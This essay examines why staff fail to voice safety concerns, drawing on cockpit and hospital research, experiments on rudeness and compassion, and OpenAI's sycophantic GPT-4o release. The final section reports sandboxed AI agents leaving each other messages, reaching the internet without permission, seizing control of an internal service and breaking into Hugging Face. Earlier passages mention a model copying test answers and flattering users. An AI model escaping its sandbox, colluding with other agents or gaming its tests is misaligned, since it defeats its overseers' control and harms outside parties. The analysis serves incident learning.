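Some evidence on why people hesitate to speak up comes from operating theatres. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, put 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions through a simulated operation and analysed what they said afterwards about speaking up. The five hurdles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for experience, expected repercussions and familiarity with the person they would have to challenge. Familiarity was also among the five things they most often said made speaking up easier. A gentle workplace, where people tend to know and like each other, could plausibly both hinder and help speaking up. These are people's own explanations, though, and many would rather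 admit they were unsure than afraid.

A simulator experiment could separate the causes better by giving every crew the same fault and varying who had made the mistake, how well the pilots knew each other and whether a second instrument confirmed the problem. Researchers would record when somebody first mentioned the problem and when somebody first said what to do about it. If friendly crews were quicker to mention it but slower to demand action, kindness would be both helping and hindering. The cockpit studies mostly concern warnings to a superior, whereas an engineer at an AI company may need to correct a friend of equal rank.

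### Crew resource management and graded assertion

In June 1979, after several accidents, the NTSB recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews in decisions and train other crew members to be assertive. This kind of training became known as *crew resource management*. The FAA passed the recommendation on but did not set specific requirements. Air Florida was among the many airlines that placed little or no emphasis on such training.

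The training later became compulsory, but the problem continued. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a first officer in a 2009 crash did not press the captain on whether to continue the approach while they struggled with a wing flap fault. The NTSB then asked the FAA to require role-playing or simulator exercises that teach first officers to voice concerns and captains to support them when they do.

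One technique is *graded assertion*, in which a speaker who gets no adequate response becomes more explicit, moving from the concern to the danger to a demand. On Flight 90 the first officer might have said that the engine readings looked wrong, then that the aircraft might not have enough power to fly, and then "reject the takeoff". He raised the concern several times but never made the demand.

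Hospitals have adopted similar methods. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation describes a "two-challenge rule", in which someone with a concern raises it calmly and, if nobody acknowledges it, repeats it with more emphasis. If that fails too, they take it to another person, such as a supervisor with the authority to intervene. The engineer who found that a model had copied its test answers could use the same rule, since she has hours rather than seconds to act. She could tell her colleague that the safety score is meaningless and that the launch should wait. If he dismisses the concern twice, she could go to someone who can stop the launch.

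CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, advises each work area to agree on standard wording for raising concerns, and advises the area's leaders to accept that wording. This should help especially where people are trying to be nice, because a colleague has less reason to hear a phrase as an insult if everyone has agreed that it means "stop and check".

### Does the training work?

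Raemer and colleagues' study was also a randomized experiment. Between 2008 and 2011, they gave 35 of the anaesthetists a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, while the other 36 took it afterwards. During the operation, the anaesthetists faced problems that called for challenging a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The researchers watched the videos and found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations. The study was so small that it could have missed a modest benefit, but the workshop clearly had no large effect.

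Training seems to work better for nurses. PSNet's *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023) summarizes Chen and colleagues' review of 11 studies, which found that such training significantly improved nurses' speaking up, but not their attitudes or confidence. Similarly, nurses in the first Cedars-Sinai pilot filed many more reports without feeling much safer. A script may help people speak while they are still nervous. An earlier review, also summarized by PSNet, found that assertiveness training was effective for nurses and medical trainees, though none of the studies tested its direct effect on clinical outcomes.

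The anaesthetists were fully trained and may have had more settled habits. The length of training could also matter, since Chen and colleagues found that training needed enough time and a mixture of teaching methods. Some recent courses are much longer than 50 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) describes a 200-minute course in which novice nurses learn the two-challenge rule and then treat simulated patients in virtual reality.

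Aviation research also gives some support for training. For her doctoral dissertation, Perkins analysed data from 1,600 pilots at a large American airline and concluded that advanced training in interpersonal skills, including psychological safety, makes pilots less likely to silence themselves.

Other recent work on hospitals is more sceptical that training in communication skills is enough. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) describes an attempt to make it simpler for nurses to escalate a concern. The new pathway looked promising, but the evidence came from a voluntary survey, and some staff may not speak up even in hospitals that strongly oppose retaliation.

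*Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up behavior* (2026) reports survey results suggesting that improving just culture or psychological safety alone may not lead more nurses to speak up. It recommends that leaders ask for concerns, respond without defensiveness and tell people what happened next, and that hospitals provide clear reporting routes and protection from retaliation. The survey was cross-sectional, so it cannot show what would happen if a hospital made these changes.

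## Experiments on rude teams and kind teams

First officers soften their warnings to captains, but the cockpit studies cannot show whether a harsher or a kinder crew would have spoken more plainly. Hospital surveys have a similar weakness because, as *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* points out, rudeness may cause errors, or exhausted staff may be both ruder and more careless. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to encounter rudeness or to have a reason to feel compassion. Their results give some support to both sides. Rude remarks made medical teams perform worse and apparently share less information, while compassion made people inflate their feedback.

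### Rude experts and impatient surgeons

Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015) recruited 24 teams from newborn intensive care units at four Israeli hospitals for *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*. Each team of one doctor and two nurses treated a mannequin of a premature baby. The baby developed a serious bowel disease, and later a leaking line caused fluid to build up around its heart.

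The teams believed that a visiting American expert was watching them by webcam. In recorded messages, he told some teams, chosen at random, that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes into the exercise, he added that medical staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other teams heard neutral recordings. None of the messages mentioned the team's own work.

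Three judges, who did not know which teams the expert had insulted, rated every participant from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent).

| | Neutral expert | Rude expert |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis overall | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Procedures overall | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| Noticing breathing trouble (early) | 3.39 | 3.20 (not significant) |
| Noticing fluid around the heart (late) | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The overall gaps are about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a large effect for a few sentences from a stranger. The insulted teams also shared vital information less well and seemed less comfortable asking each other for help. Riskin and colleagues concluded that poorer information sharing had harmed diagnosis and that reluctance to seek help had harmed the procedures. But the same judges rated everything, using only one question about sharing and one about seeking help. A judge who saw a team miss the diagnosis may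 have marked down its communication as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rudeness harms performance than that it does so by making people withhold information.

The article's discussion also overstates the effect. It attributes 52% of the variation in diagnosis to rudeness and compares this with 23% for chronic sleep loss in doctors, but the 52% comes from a model that also includes information sharing and help seeking. Rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures.

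GeriPal's *impact of rudeness on meded performance* questions whether the expert's rudeness did the harm. He was eminent and had in effect told the teams that he expected little of them, which might unsettle people however politely he put it. A follow-up, *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), makes this explanation less likely. Riskin's team tested 39 newborn intensive care teams, with the baby's mother as the rude person, and the insulted teams again did worse. A computer exercise beforehand, designed to make staff less sensitive to hostility, prevented most of the damage.

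Katz and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect among trainee anaesthetists at three American hospitals. During a simulated operation, the patient began to bleed internally. An actor played the surgeon, who was courteous with 34 of the trainees and impatient and rude with the other 33. Of those with the courteous surgeon, 91% performed as well as a trainee should, compared with 64% of those with the rude one. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* attributes the difference largely to trainees failing to recognize the bleeding and react to it. The two groups rated their own performance about equally, so staff may not notice how much rudeness affects their work.

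The results for teamwork are less consistent. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a systematic review, summarizes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2020) with 58 nurses in teams of two to four. An actor was briefly rude to some of the teams before they resuscitated a mannequin. The rudeness did not significantly affect their overall scores for resuscitation or teamwork. However, 66% of the teams that met the rude actor gave two shocks, a major breach of protocol, and none of the others did. That difference is large, but it concerns only one of many possible mistakes, and there were at most 29 teams.

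These experiments are a good reason not to tolerate contempt at work. They are weaker evidence for a gentle culture, because the comparison groups met someone neutral or courteous, not someone especially kind. The rude remarks, such as the expert's sneer at Israeli medicine, also had nothing to do with the quality of the work. None of the experiments tested blunt criticism of the work itself, such as an engineer telling a colleague that his safety score is false.

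### Compassion and inflated feedback

*Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017) tested whether compassion makes people less honest about poor work. In the first study, 396 American students read a weak essay by someone who supposedly wanted to enter graduate school, and rated it privately. They then read a personal message from the writer, who said either that a cousin and childhood friend had died two days earlier or that the writer had been grocery shopping. Finally, the students rated the essay again, knowing that the writer would see these ratings and could use them to improve it before entering it in a contest.

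| Average rating out of 100 | Private | Shown to the writer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer who had lost a cousin | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Writer who had been shopping | 27.0 | 29.1 | 2.1 |

Students in both groups inflated their ratings, but those who had read about the death inflated them more. The difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, which amounted to only about three points. A bereaved writer who received 30 out of 100 would still have learned that the essay was poor. If compassion has the same effect on an engineer, she may describe a serious failure as slightly less serious, but she would probably still mention it.

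Lupoli and colleagues suggest that compassion works partly by making people want to avoid causing emotional harm. The students who had read about the death said that avoiding such harm mattered more to them, but this accounted for only about 6% of the extra inflation. Compassion did not reduce how much they said they cared about being honest or helping the writer improve. People may therefore soften criticism while believing that they value honesty.

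The second study, of 139 online workers, did not manipulate compassion. Those who described themselves as more compassionate inflated their feedback more, but the correlation was modest (.18). In the third study, which tested a different kind of lie, 432 students said which side of a square contained more dots. Answering "right" earned more money than answering "left", even when it was clearly wrong. When the money went to a malaria charity, students who had just seen pictures of suffering gave the clearly false answer 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest. When the students kept the money, compassion made no significant difference.

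The charity result suggests that compassion can also encourage people to misstate facts for a good cause, which matters for reporting. An engineer who believes that a product will help sick people might be tempted to read an ambiguous test result favourably. But that situation is very different from a student pressing the wrong key to earn a few cents for mosquito nets. The lies in these studies were also all told to or for strangers. Lupoli and colleagues think the effect could be stronger between friends or co-workers, but they did not test this.

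### Obvious flaws that people don't mention

People can also spare someone's feelings by saying nothing. In *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), researchers with lipstick, chocolate or red marker smeared on their faces asked people on a university campus to take a survey. Of the 155 people who admitted noticing the smear, only four mentioned it. Another 57 said they had not seen it, but it was so obvious that Abi-Esber and colleagues suspected some of them were avoiding an awkward conversation.

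When the researchers asked people why they had kept quiet, 40% of the answers concerned the other person, such as not wanting to embarrass her, and 37% concerned the respondent, such as not wanting to seem rude. Only 3% mentioned that speaking up might have helped.

This suggested that people underestimate how much others want to know about a problem, and five experiments supported the idea. In each, some people guessed how much another person would want feedback, while others said how much they wanted it themselves.

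| Situation | Guess by the person who could speak up | Wish of the person with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined minor problems at work | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Imagined serious problems at work | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Remembered incidents | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Remembered incidents, all without feedback | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Real feedback between friends, roommates or partners | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Speech contest, before the practice speech | 5.2 | 7.3 |

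(The scale ran from 0 to 10, except in the speech contest, where it began at 1.)

People misjudged how much a colleague would want to hear about a problem, and they were further off for serious problems, such as repeated errors in a report, than for minor ones, such as a sweat stain. They expected the colleague to be less keen to hear about a serious problem, but people wanted to know about both kinds almost equally. The serious problems also reflected worse on whoever had caused them, which may be why others expected them to be unwelcome. An engineer who discovers that a colleague's model cheated might likewise underestimate how much the colleague wants to know.

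In the imagined situations, people underestimated how much close friends wanted feedback about as much as they did with strangers. When pairs who knew each other well met online to exchange real feedback, 86% of those due to receive it said they would choose to receive it, but only 48% of those due to give it would have chosen to give it.

Speakers in the speech contest rated the feedback as slightly more valuable afterward than they had expected, which is some evidence that people don't claim to want criticism only because it sounds mature. Speakers who received more constructive suggestions also improved more, but this correlation is weak support for the value of feedback, because worse practice speeches attracted more suggestions and had more room to improve.

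Another experiment tested ways of correcting the mistake. When people first imagined having the problem themselves, their average guess rose from 4.2 to 5.8, closing a little over 40% of the gap. Imagining that somebody else would deliver the feedback raised it to only 5.1. The researchers measured only what people believed, which can differ a good deal from whether they speak up. In the imagined work situations, people rated their own likelihood of speaking up at an average of 6.3 out of 10, yet on campus almost nobody spoke up. The situations were not the same, but this is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which nurses predict their own reporting.

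This paper calls for extra care because one of its four authors is Francesca Gino. The researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that examines published data, reported evidence of fraud in several other papers she co-wrote. She denies the allegations. According to this paper's author note, Gino helped only with the concept and the writing, while Abi-Esber led the investigation and analysis. The team registered its plans for the five experiments in advance and posted the data. Many Co-Authors, a project that documents who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, covers this one in *Living #5*.

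### The argument that niceness suppresses criticism

These results seem to support the worry that a gentle culture leads to fewer reports, but the experiments test only two of the five premises the full argument needs.

| Premise | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| 1. People in a gentle workplace feel more compassion for their colleagues. | Not tested |
| 2. Compassion makes people soften criticism. | Supported, but the effect is modest and concerns strangers |
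| 3. People often keep quiet about a flaw to spare someone's feelings. | Supported by the reasons people gave |
| 4. People who soften or withhold feedback also withhold incident reports. | Not tested |
| 5. A gentle culture loses more reports this way than it gains by making people less afraid. | Not tested |

The first premise is plausible, but gentle manners need not reflect strong feelings. Lupoli and colleagues induced compassion by telling people about a recent death, which is a much stronger prompt than a friendly office. People at a harsh company may also feel compassion for a colleague, especially if they expect the boss to shout at him.

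The fourth premise is the least certain, because giving feedback differs from filing a report. Someone who writes to a safety team does not have to see a colleague's disappointment. People thought feedback would be more welcome when they imagined somebody else delivering it, so part of their reluctance may come from the conversation itself. A tester at an AI company may also have a duty to report, unlike a passer-by who notices lipstick. But a report can harm a colleague more than private feedback, and the tester may have to work with that colleague for years.

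The participants and settings of these experiments limit what they can show about reporting. Riskin and Katz studied medical staff doing work close to their normal jobs, which makes their results more relevant than those from students rating essays. But their simulations were short, and the rude person was a stranger. In a real workplace, people gradually learn which colleagues welcome bad news and which only say they do, which could make the effects stronger or weaker. None of the researchers counted incident reports. Their experiments make it plausible that both contempt and compassion could suppress a warning at an AI company, but they don't show how often either would.

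Rudeness lowered medical performance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and compassion inflated essay ratings by about a third. These are different outcomes, so comparing the effect sizes does not show that harshness suppresses more reports than kindness does. To test the fifth premise, researchers would have to vary fear and warmth in the same experiment and count how many people reported the same problem.

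### Psychological safety without niceness

Defenders of psychological safety reply to this argument that the term doesn't mean being nice. In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025), Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey list that idea among several common misconceptions. They regard psychological safety as permission to be candid, which can make conversations less comfortable.

They are right about the definition, but this defence does not extend to a gentle culture. A company that tries to make its staff feel safe could end up rewarding pleasantness, because managers can see whether a meeting was friendly more easily than they can see what people decided not to say. Members of a team that has never had a serious disagreement might also honestly say in a survey that it is safe to disagree.

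*Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams* (Bradley et al., 2012) provides some evidence that psychologically safe teams can argue productively. Among 117 student project teams, more task conflict, meaning disagreement about the work itself, went with better performance in teams with high psychological safety. This fits what Edmondson heard from a successful team at the office furniture company.

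Bradley and colleagues did not assign teams to be safe or unsafe, so something else about the safe teams may explain the result. They also showed that disagreement was more useful in those teams, but that does not mean it was more common. For incident reporting, the harder problem is often starting the disagreement. If an engineer never tells her colleague that the test score is false, it doesn't matter how well they would have handled the argument.

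### Safe teams that cheat or grow careless

Some researchers have found disadvantages even to psychological safety in the strict sense. In *Thick as Thieves*, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) gave 126 student teams an opportunity to cheat. They also measured whether members tended to judge actions by their results (a "utilitarian" orientation) or by whether the actions followed the rules. More utilitarian teams behaved less ethically, especially when psychological safety was high.

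A likely explanation is that people who feel safe will voice bad ideas as well as good ones. Someone who doesn't fear embarrassment may be more willing to suggest cheating, and the others might agree if they care mainly about the outcome. At an AI company, a close team might openly discuss a model's failed test and then agree to leave it out of the launch report because they believe the product will do so much good. Psychological safety within a team therefore doesn't guarantee that its members will report a problem outside it. However, the evidence comes from students with little to lose, and the effect depended on the team's values.

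*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports another limit, which applies to routine work. People did standard tasks better as psychological safety rose from low to moderate levels, but worse when it was very high. The decline was smaller where people felt collectively accountable for results. People who expect few consequences for mistakes may take less care over dull work or spend more time trying new ideas.

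This finding is about job performance, not reporting. But much of the work of noticing AI incidents is routine, such as reading long test logs that rarely contain anything unusual. If very high psychological safety makes people skim those logs, they may miss incidents they would have been willing to report. The role of accountability is encouraging for just culture, which keeps people accountable.

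### Real and assigned dissent

A company worried that niceness discourages criticism could make criticism part of somebody's job, for example by appointing a devil's advocate before each launch to argue that the product is not ready. This should make criticism less awkward, because people are less likely to take offence at a colleague who is doing what the manager asked.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to disagree. Sincere dissent led the others to come up with more and better ideas. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

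This may be partly because a sincere dissenter risks the group's disapproval, so the others have to ask why she thinks the risk is worth taking. When they know that someone is playing a role, they can admire the performance and feel that they have considered the other side. A nice team is comfortable with a devil's advocate because nobody has to take the criticism personally, but that may also make the criticism easier to dismiss.

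Nemeth and her colleagues studied how people think about a question of judgement, but incident reports often concern facts. If an appointed reviewer finds in the log that the model copied the answer key, her colleagues can check the log themselves, so her sincerity hardly matters. It would matter more if the log were ambiguous and she had only a feeling that something was wrong.

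## Testers' doubts before OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some of its testers thought the new version seemed slightly off, though they had little more than a feeling to go on. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered people absurdly, and withdrew it within days. It then published an unusually detailed account of the decision.

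### Release and rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also fuelled people's anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

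By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

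The rollback only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. If the testers were comparing the April version with a March version that already flattered people, that could be why the April version seemed only slightly off.

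### What the tests measured

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | High scores |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users preferred it and returned more often |
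| Spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff, who called these "vibe checks" | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the first three checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

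The A/B test was particularly unlikely to catch the problem. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The test also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was checking for the same approval it had trained the model to win. The test measured that approval accurately, but people often like flattery, so the result was little evidence that the model was behaving well.

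OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the sycophancy. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Where the warning failed

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

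Testers noticed that something was odd, which is the first of the six steps a report has to go through. They also told others, and the concern reached people who could have stopped the launch, but those people did not act on it.

The second step, recognising the problem, is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. It said some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A complaint about style is easy to overrule, since users are arguably better judges of style than staff.

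Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, give a somewhat different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said the new version felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

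Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never entered it as a formal finding. In that case the testers had a fairly precise concern, which became vaguer before it reached the people making the decision. Employees may also have remembered their doubts as more precise than they had been once they knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI has not published what the testers wrote at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers were vague, softened a clear opinion, or had it softened by someone else.

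### Would bluntness have helped?

The public record does not show how gentle the team was. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists describe how testers and product staff spoke to each other, whether anyone held back to spare a colleague's feelings, or whether anyone feared the consequences of objecting. Some of the journalists' sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, but talking to a newspaper carries a very different risk from telling a colleague that a model seems odd. The case is therefore not evidence that kindness suppressed a warning.

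Testers might have helped a little by being blunter. "This model flatters people, and we should not launch it" is much harder to treat as a remark about style than "it feels slightly off". The blunt version also makes clear what should happen next, as did the crew obligation statements that pilots preferred. But a blunt tester would still have had no measurement to set against the favourable ones, and a manager could reasonably have asked how she knew.

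Specific feedback would probably have been more useful than harsh feedback. A tester could have given the old and new versions of the model the same twenty terrible business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. This would have taken an afternoon and required no rudeness, but the tester would first have had to realise that flattery was the problem.

Two other warnings at OpenAI suggest that even a specific concern may not be enough. The first was about the training method. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers that users preferred in side-by-side comparisons, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) that Low (2025) reposted. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because the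 model was so popular. Staff identified a cause and a danger, though the article does not say how strongly they pressed the warning.

The second warning came from research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. Safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. But as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until it learned how badly some users had been affected.

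The researchers were unsure how hard to push, which is the closest these accounts come to describing mitigated speech. They may have wanted to stay on good terms with the product team, doubted their own evidence, or expected to lose the argument. Being blunter would have helped most in the first case.

### Letting a doubt stop a launch

A company could instead decide in advance which doubts are enough to delay a release. Testers who raised those doubts would then not have to argue that they outweigh good results.

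Invented figures illustrate why even a vague doubt can deserve this much weight. Suppose 10 out of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and testers object to 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 6 flawed updates and 18 sound ones, so an update they objected to would have a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of being flawed. If users like flattering models at least as much as sound ones, a good A/B test result does not reduce the chance that the flaw is flattery.

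About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a 25% chance of a serious flaw seems like a good reason to wait a few days and investigate. But at that rate, the company would delay three sound updates for every flawed one. Product staff would soon resent that, especially if testers could never explain what was bothering them. If testers objected to sound updates as often as to flawed ones, their doubts wouldn't help identify the flawed ones, and the rule would only cause delays.

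A sensible version of the rule might therefore let a tester's doubt pause a launch but not cancel it. During the pause, someone would have to turn "it feels off" into a testable question. This might well have worked in April 2025, because staff were already building tests for sycophancy, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company could also record testers' doubts and what became of them, which would show over time whose instincts to trust.

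However, a rule that testers' doubts automatically delay a launch might make a nice team less candid. A tester whose remarks are only advice can mention a doubt without doing her colleagues much harm. If mentioning it would delay their launch, she may decide that it isn't strong enough to bring up. One precaution would be to ask every tester separately, before anyone sees the A/B results, whether they would release the model. Answering would then be a routine part of the job, and favourable results could not influence the answers.

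### What OpenAI changed

In its second post, OpenAI promised six improvements. The most relevant was to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Formally approve behaviour before each launch, and let qualitative doubts block it | A blocking alignment evaluation in 2026, but no published case of testers' doubts stopping a launch |
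| Give spot checks more weight | Hard to see from outside |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Clear progress |
| Better test whether models follow OpenAI's principles for their behaviour | Some progress, including tests for sycophancy and alignment |
| Sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | At least partly kept |

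The best evidence of progress comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the new default model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that in early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The improvement may look larger than it was because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on scores of this kind, but the company now had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the model's popularity.

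OpenAI's later tests went further in some ways. By April 2026, OpenAI was also estimating how often a new model produced forbidden content in conversations that resembled ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations that test how a model responds to people who are distressed or becoming dependent on it. The card gives no separate score for sycophancy, although OpenAI may measure it internally.

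An update in August 2026 tested some of these promises. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new main model's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the version released in June. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for normal use, but the increase was statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) disclosed this result and noted that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. The company launched the update and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

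As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead when trials with real users gave better results than another check. This time the decision was easier to defend, because the trials measured harmful answers as well as user satisfaction and OpenAI published the unfavourable result. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial can easily miss a change in them. And because the warning this time was a number, the case doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a tester who had only a bad feeling.

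OpenAI has since made at least one check of model behaviour formally binding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September after a summer of incidents involving the company's agents, mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before staff can use it internally. The overview does not specify whether a tester's doubt could also block a model if no measurement supported it.

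Commercial pressure has made that promise harder to keep. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive, called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, as Schechner and colleagues report. A spokeswoman said OpenAI carefully balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

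That December, executives also overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. Nothing in the article suggests that these employees were worried about safety, so OpenAI may not have broken its promise.

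## Early warnings before the 2026 AI agent break-ins

The testers who doubted GPT-4o in April 2025 had little more than a feeling to report. Some OpenAI staff had much more concrete evidence in May 2026, when they saw AI agents that the company meant to keep apart leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company had two more warnings over the next six weeks, but each time the agents' work continued or soon resumed. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

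### OpenAI's warnings by date

The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computer environments for training and testing, and could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. In May agents began using this service as a message board, and later that month some found a way to reach the internet through it. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

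| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents that were taking a hacking test and using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
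| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Apparently nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
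| 19–20 July | Another security alert led responders to the agents' activity | Stopped the tests, linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says they "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

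No outsider has checked which OpenAI employees knew what. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the terms of their work excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The published evidence about what employees knew therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

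The investigators also faced a conflict between candour and good relations. They wrote that a report like theirs could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing. They changed the tone and emphasis in places after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure.

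### Why the tests continued

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. A kinder or braver culture might help people act on signs they have understood, but it would help much less with signs they have missed.

The warning in May is the hardest to explain, because OpenAI has published little about it. The company has not said which team it was, whom the team told, or how serious the team thought the behaviour was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Some employees knew, but perhaps none of them had the authority to stop the work.

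The team seems unlikely to have kept quiet out of fear. It had found strange behaviour in a system, which is usually the easiest kind of problem to report, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone expected punishment. The team may have kept quiet out of courtesy, since people dislike interrupting a colleague's training run, but there is no evidence for that either.

A better explanation is that researchers were used to this kind of behavior. AI models often cheat in training, and OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of this cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Sometimes the company wants its agents to find shortcuts. A researcher who saw an agent go online for an answer could easily have taken it for more of the usual cheating. Agents leaving notes for each other was stranger, but researchers may have seen it as a curiosity.

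It may also have been unclear which team was responsible. An agent that sneaks onto the internet concerns both the researchers who study model behaviour and the security team. OpenAI acknowledged that such conduct does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". If each group assumes that the other is dealing with it, the report can go no further even when people are willing to talk.

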